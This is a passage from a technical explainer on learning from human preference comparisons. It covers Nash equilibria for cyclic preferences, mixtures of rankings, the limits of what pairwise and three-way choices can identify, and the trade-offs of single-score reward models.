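Even a perfect model of the pairs doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give, since each answer in the cycle loses to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore change the goal. They look for the chatbot $\pi$ that does best against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

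Here $P$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer from $\pi$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

For the cycle, let the chatbot give A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its win rates against opponents that always give the same answer are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}&\quad \tfrac12 p_A+\tfrac13 p_B+\tfrac23 p_C\\
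\text{against B:}&\quad \tfrac23 p_A+\tfrac12 p_B+\tfrac13 p_C\\
\text{against C:}&\quad \tfrac13 p_A+\tfrac23 p_B+\tfrac12 p_C.
\end{aligned}$$

These always average 1/2, so the lowest can reach 1/2 only if all three are equal, which requires $p_A=p_B=p_C=1/3$. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, so Ana, Ben and Chloe each get their best, middle and worst answers equally often.

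A single score gives a different result if the chatbot is initially more likely to give some answers than others. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Equal scores leave these probabilities unchanged, so an opponent that always gave C would win 58 per cent of the time.

The equilibrium can be a single answer rather than a mixture. In the example with majorities of 60, 88 and 60 per cent, A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium is always to give A, although the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first. A model of pairs also depends less on which questions the researchers ask, because with unlimited data it gives the right probability for each pair, however often people compared that pair.

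Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is more stable too. In their version of the cycle, a slight change in the sizes of three groups of people changes the equilibrium mixture only slightly, but it changes which answer scores highest. That affects the chatbot's behaviour only if training ignores the reference model. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, such small differences in score have little effect on the chatbot's answers.

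A chatbot trained only against its latest version could cycle from mostly A to mostly C to mostly B instead of reaching the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues train it against a blend of the current chatbot and the reference model. They prove that the chatbot then approaches the equilibrium of a game that includes the usual penalty, at a rate of at least $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Their method doesn't require storing earlier versions.

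They tested this on summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best of six settings for the blend beat an ordinary RLHF model in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the worst did so in 28 per cent. They caution that these results don't show which approach is better, because the two methods used different preference models and they hadn't tuned the settings carefully.

### Recovering several rankings

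The cycle came from three consistent people, so another option is to recover their rankings from the pooled answers. If people never make mistakes, only one mixture of rankings fits this example. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority preferences. The three majorities of 2/3 add up to 2, so people agree with two of the preferences on average, which means everyone must agree with exactly two. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do so, and a third of the people must hold each one. If the majorities were 60 per cent instead, many mixtures would fit.

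Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures mainly to the choices of seven language models, not people. Their formula for the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\sum_k w_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_k(i)-s_k(j))}}\right].$$

The judge uses ranking $k$ with probability $w_k$. It then chooses by coin toss with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores $s_k$. The coin toss accounts for language models sometimes refusing to choose in ethical dilemmas and picking at random.

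The number of rankings varied with the task. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixtures on pairs they had left out of the fit. The gains over a single ranking were largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of atoms, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

The model was also fitted to human answers about whom a runaway car should hit, and this revealed different rankings that the average ranking had hidden. One, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 per cent of the comparisons. Another, which protected people of high status such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26 per cent, and a third had no clear relation to the first.

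Some of the estimates may be unreliable. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, the most it allows. It estimated 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, close to that limit. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting several items together could look like separate rankings, and that they have no independent check on the rankings they found.

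### What two-way choices cannot identify

Some groups can't be identified from binary comparisons alone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives the example of a population in which half the people have linear rewards with weights $\beta$ and half have weights $-\beta$. The two halves cancel, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever $\beta$ is. If each person makes only one comparison, even data from infinitely many people can't distinguish this population from one with no preferences.

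A choice among three answers can distinguish people with opposing preferences from people with no preference. Suppose the answers have values of −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and half the people have a weight of 2 while the other half have a weight of −2. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, 44 per cent of people pick each extreme and 12 per cent pick the middle. People with no preference would pick each answer a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from economics that choices among three answers identify the whole distribution of weights under mild conditions, provided the features vary enough.

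Even a clear majority has several possible meanings, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Their results imply that all these populations produce the same majority of 2/3 for A over B:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A but picks B a third of the time | 44% | 44% | 0% |
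| Two thirds always prefer A, one third always prefer B | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| One third always prefer A, the rest toss a coin | 44% | 33% | 67% |

Anonymous forced choices give only the first column of percentages. Asking the same person twice measures lasting disagreement, and letting people answer "no preference" measures the share who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together identify both quantities. The proof assumes that the two answers are independent, so the questions should be far enough apart that people don't just repeat their first answer from memory.

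If everyone leans towards A, a developer can average people's judgments to remove the noise, but if people have lasting differences, the chatbot could give each group its own answer. Chidambaram and colleagues sort annotators into groups by their past choices and train a separate chatbot for each group. If the system doesn't know who is asking, they combine these chatbots to minimise the worst loss to any group. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, with equal steps between best, middle and worst, this again means giving each answer a third of the time.

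### The case for a single score

Fitting a single score to each answer uses every comparison to estimate the gap between any two scores. Suppose ten answers follow a Bradley–Terry model, all the probabilities are close to 50 per cent, and people compare every pair equally often. The variance of each estimated gap is then a fifth of what it would be with only that pair's own comparisons, so a model that treated the pairs separately would need five times as many comparisons to be equally accurate.

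Flexible models can also fit noise as if it were preference. If people are indifferent between three answers and one person labels each pair, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. The General Preference Model can reproduce that cycle, while a single score gives a three-way tie, which is correct. Chance alone could account for more than half of the cyclic part that Xing found in the Chatbot Arena votes, and much of what a pair model could add there would therefore be noise. It is also uncertain whether individual people have real cycles in their preferences outside experiments designed to cause them.

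The extra numbers add little to the size of a reward model, where a small layer on top of billions of parameters produces the vector. They matter more when each item has its own scores. For 50 items, a single ranking has 49 free parameters, and a mixture of five rankings with coin tosses has 254.

A single number is also easier to inspect. A developer can check the highest-scoring answers for mistakes and discard training data that scores below a threshold. In a pair model, an answer's value depends on its opponents. When Zhang and colleagues train a chatbot, they average each answer's log-odds of beating other answers from the same chatbot. In the cycle, C has the highest average while the chatbot mostly gives A, but B does once it mostly gives C. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the scores from each pair of coordinates separate during training, so a developer has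 several changing numbers to watch.

Chatbots already vary their wording, but drawing answers at random from a mixture can also vary the substance. That may be fine for a choice between a brief poem and a moving one, but not if the answers recommend different doses of a medicine.

A single score has limits even without cycles. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people's rewards differ, anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward. Standard training instead ranks answers by their average wins, known as the Borda count. In the three-answer cycle, the answers tie, and choosing any of them does equally well on average. The loss is more serious when the Borda count contradicts a majority preference, as it did when the Bradley–Terry fit put B above A.

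A developer can test whether the more flexible pair model is worth its drawbacks by asking the same judges again about the triples with the strongest cycles. If the pair model predicts the new answers no better than the single score does, the cycles were probably noise.
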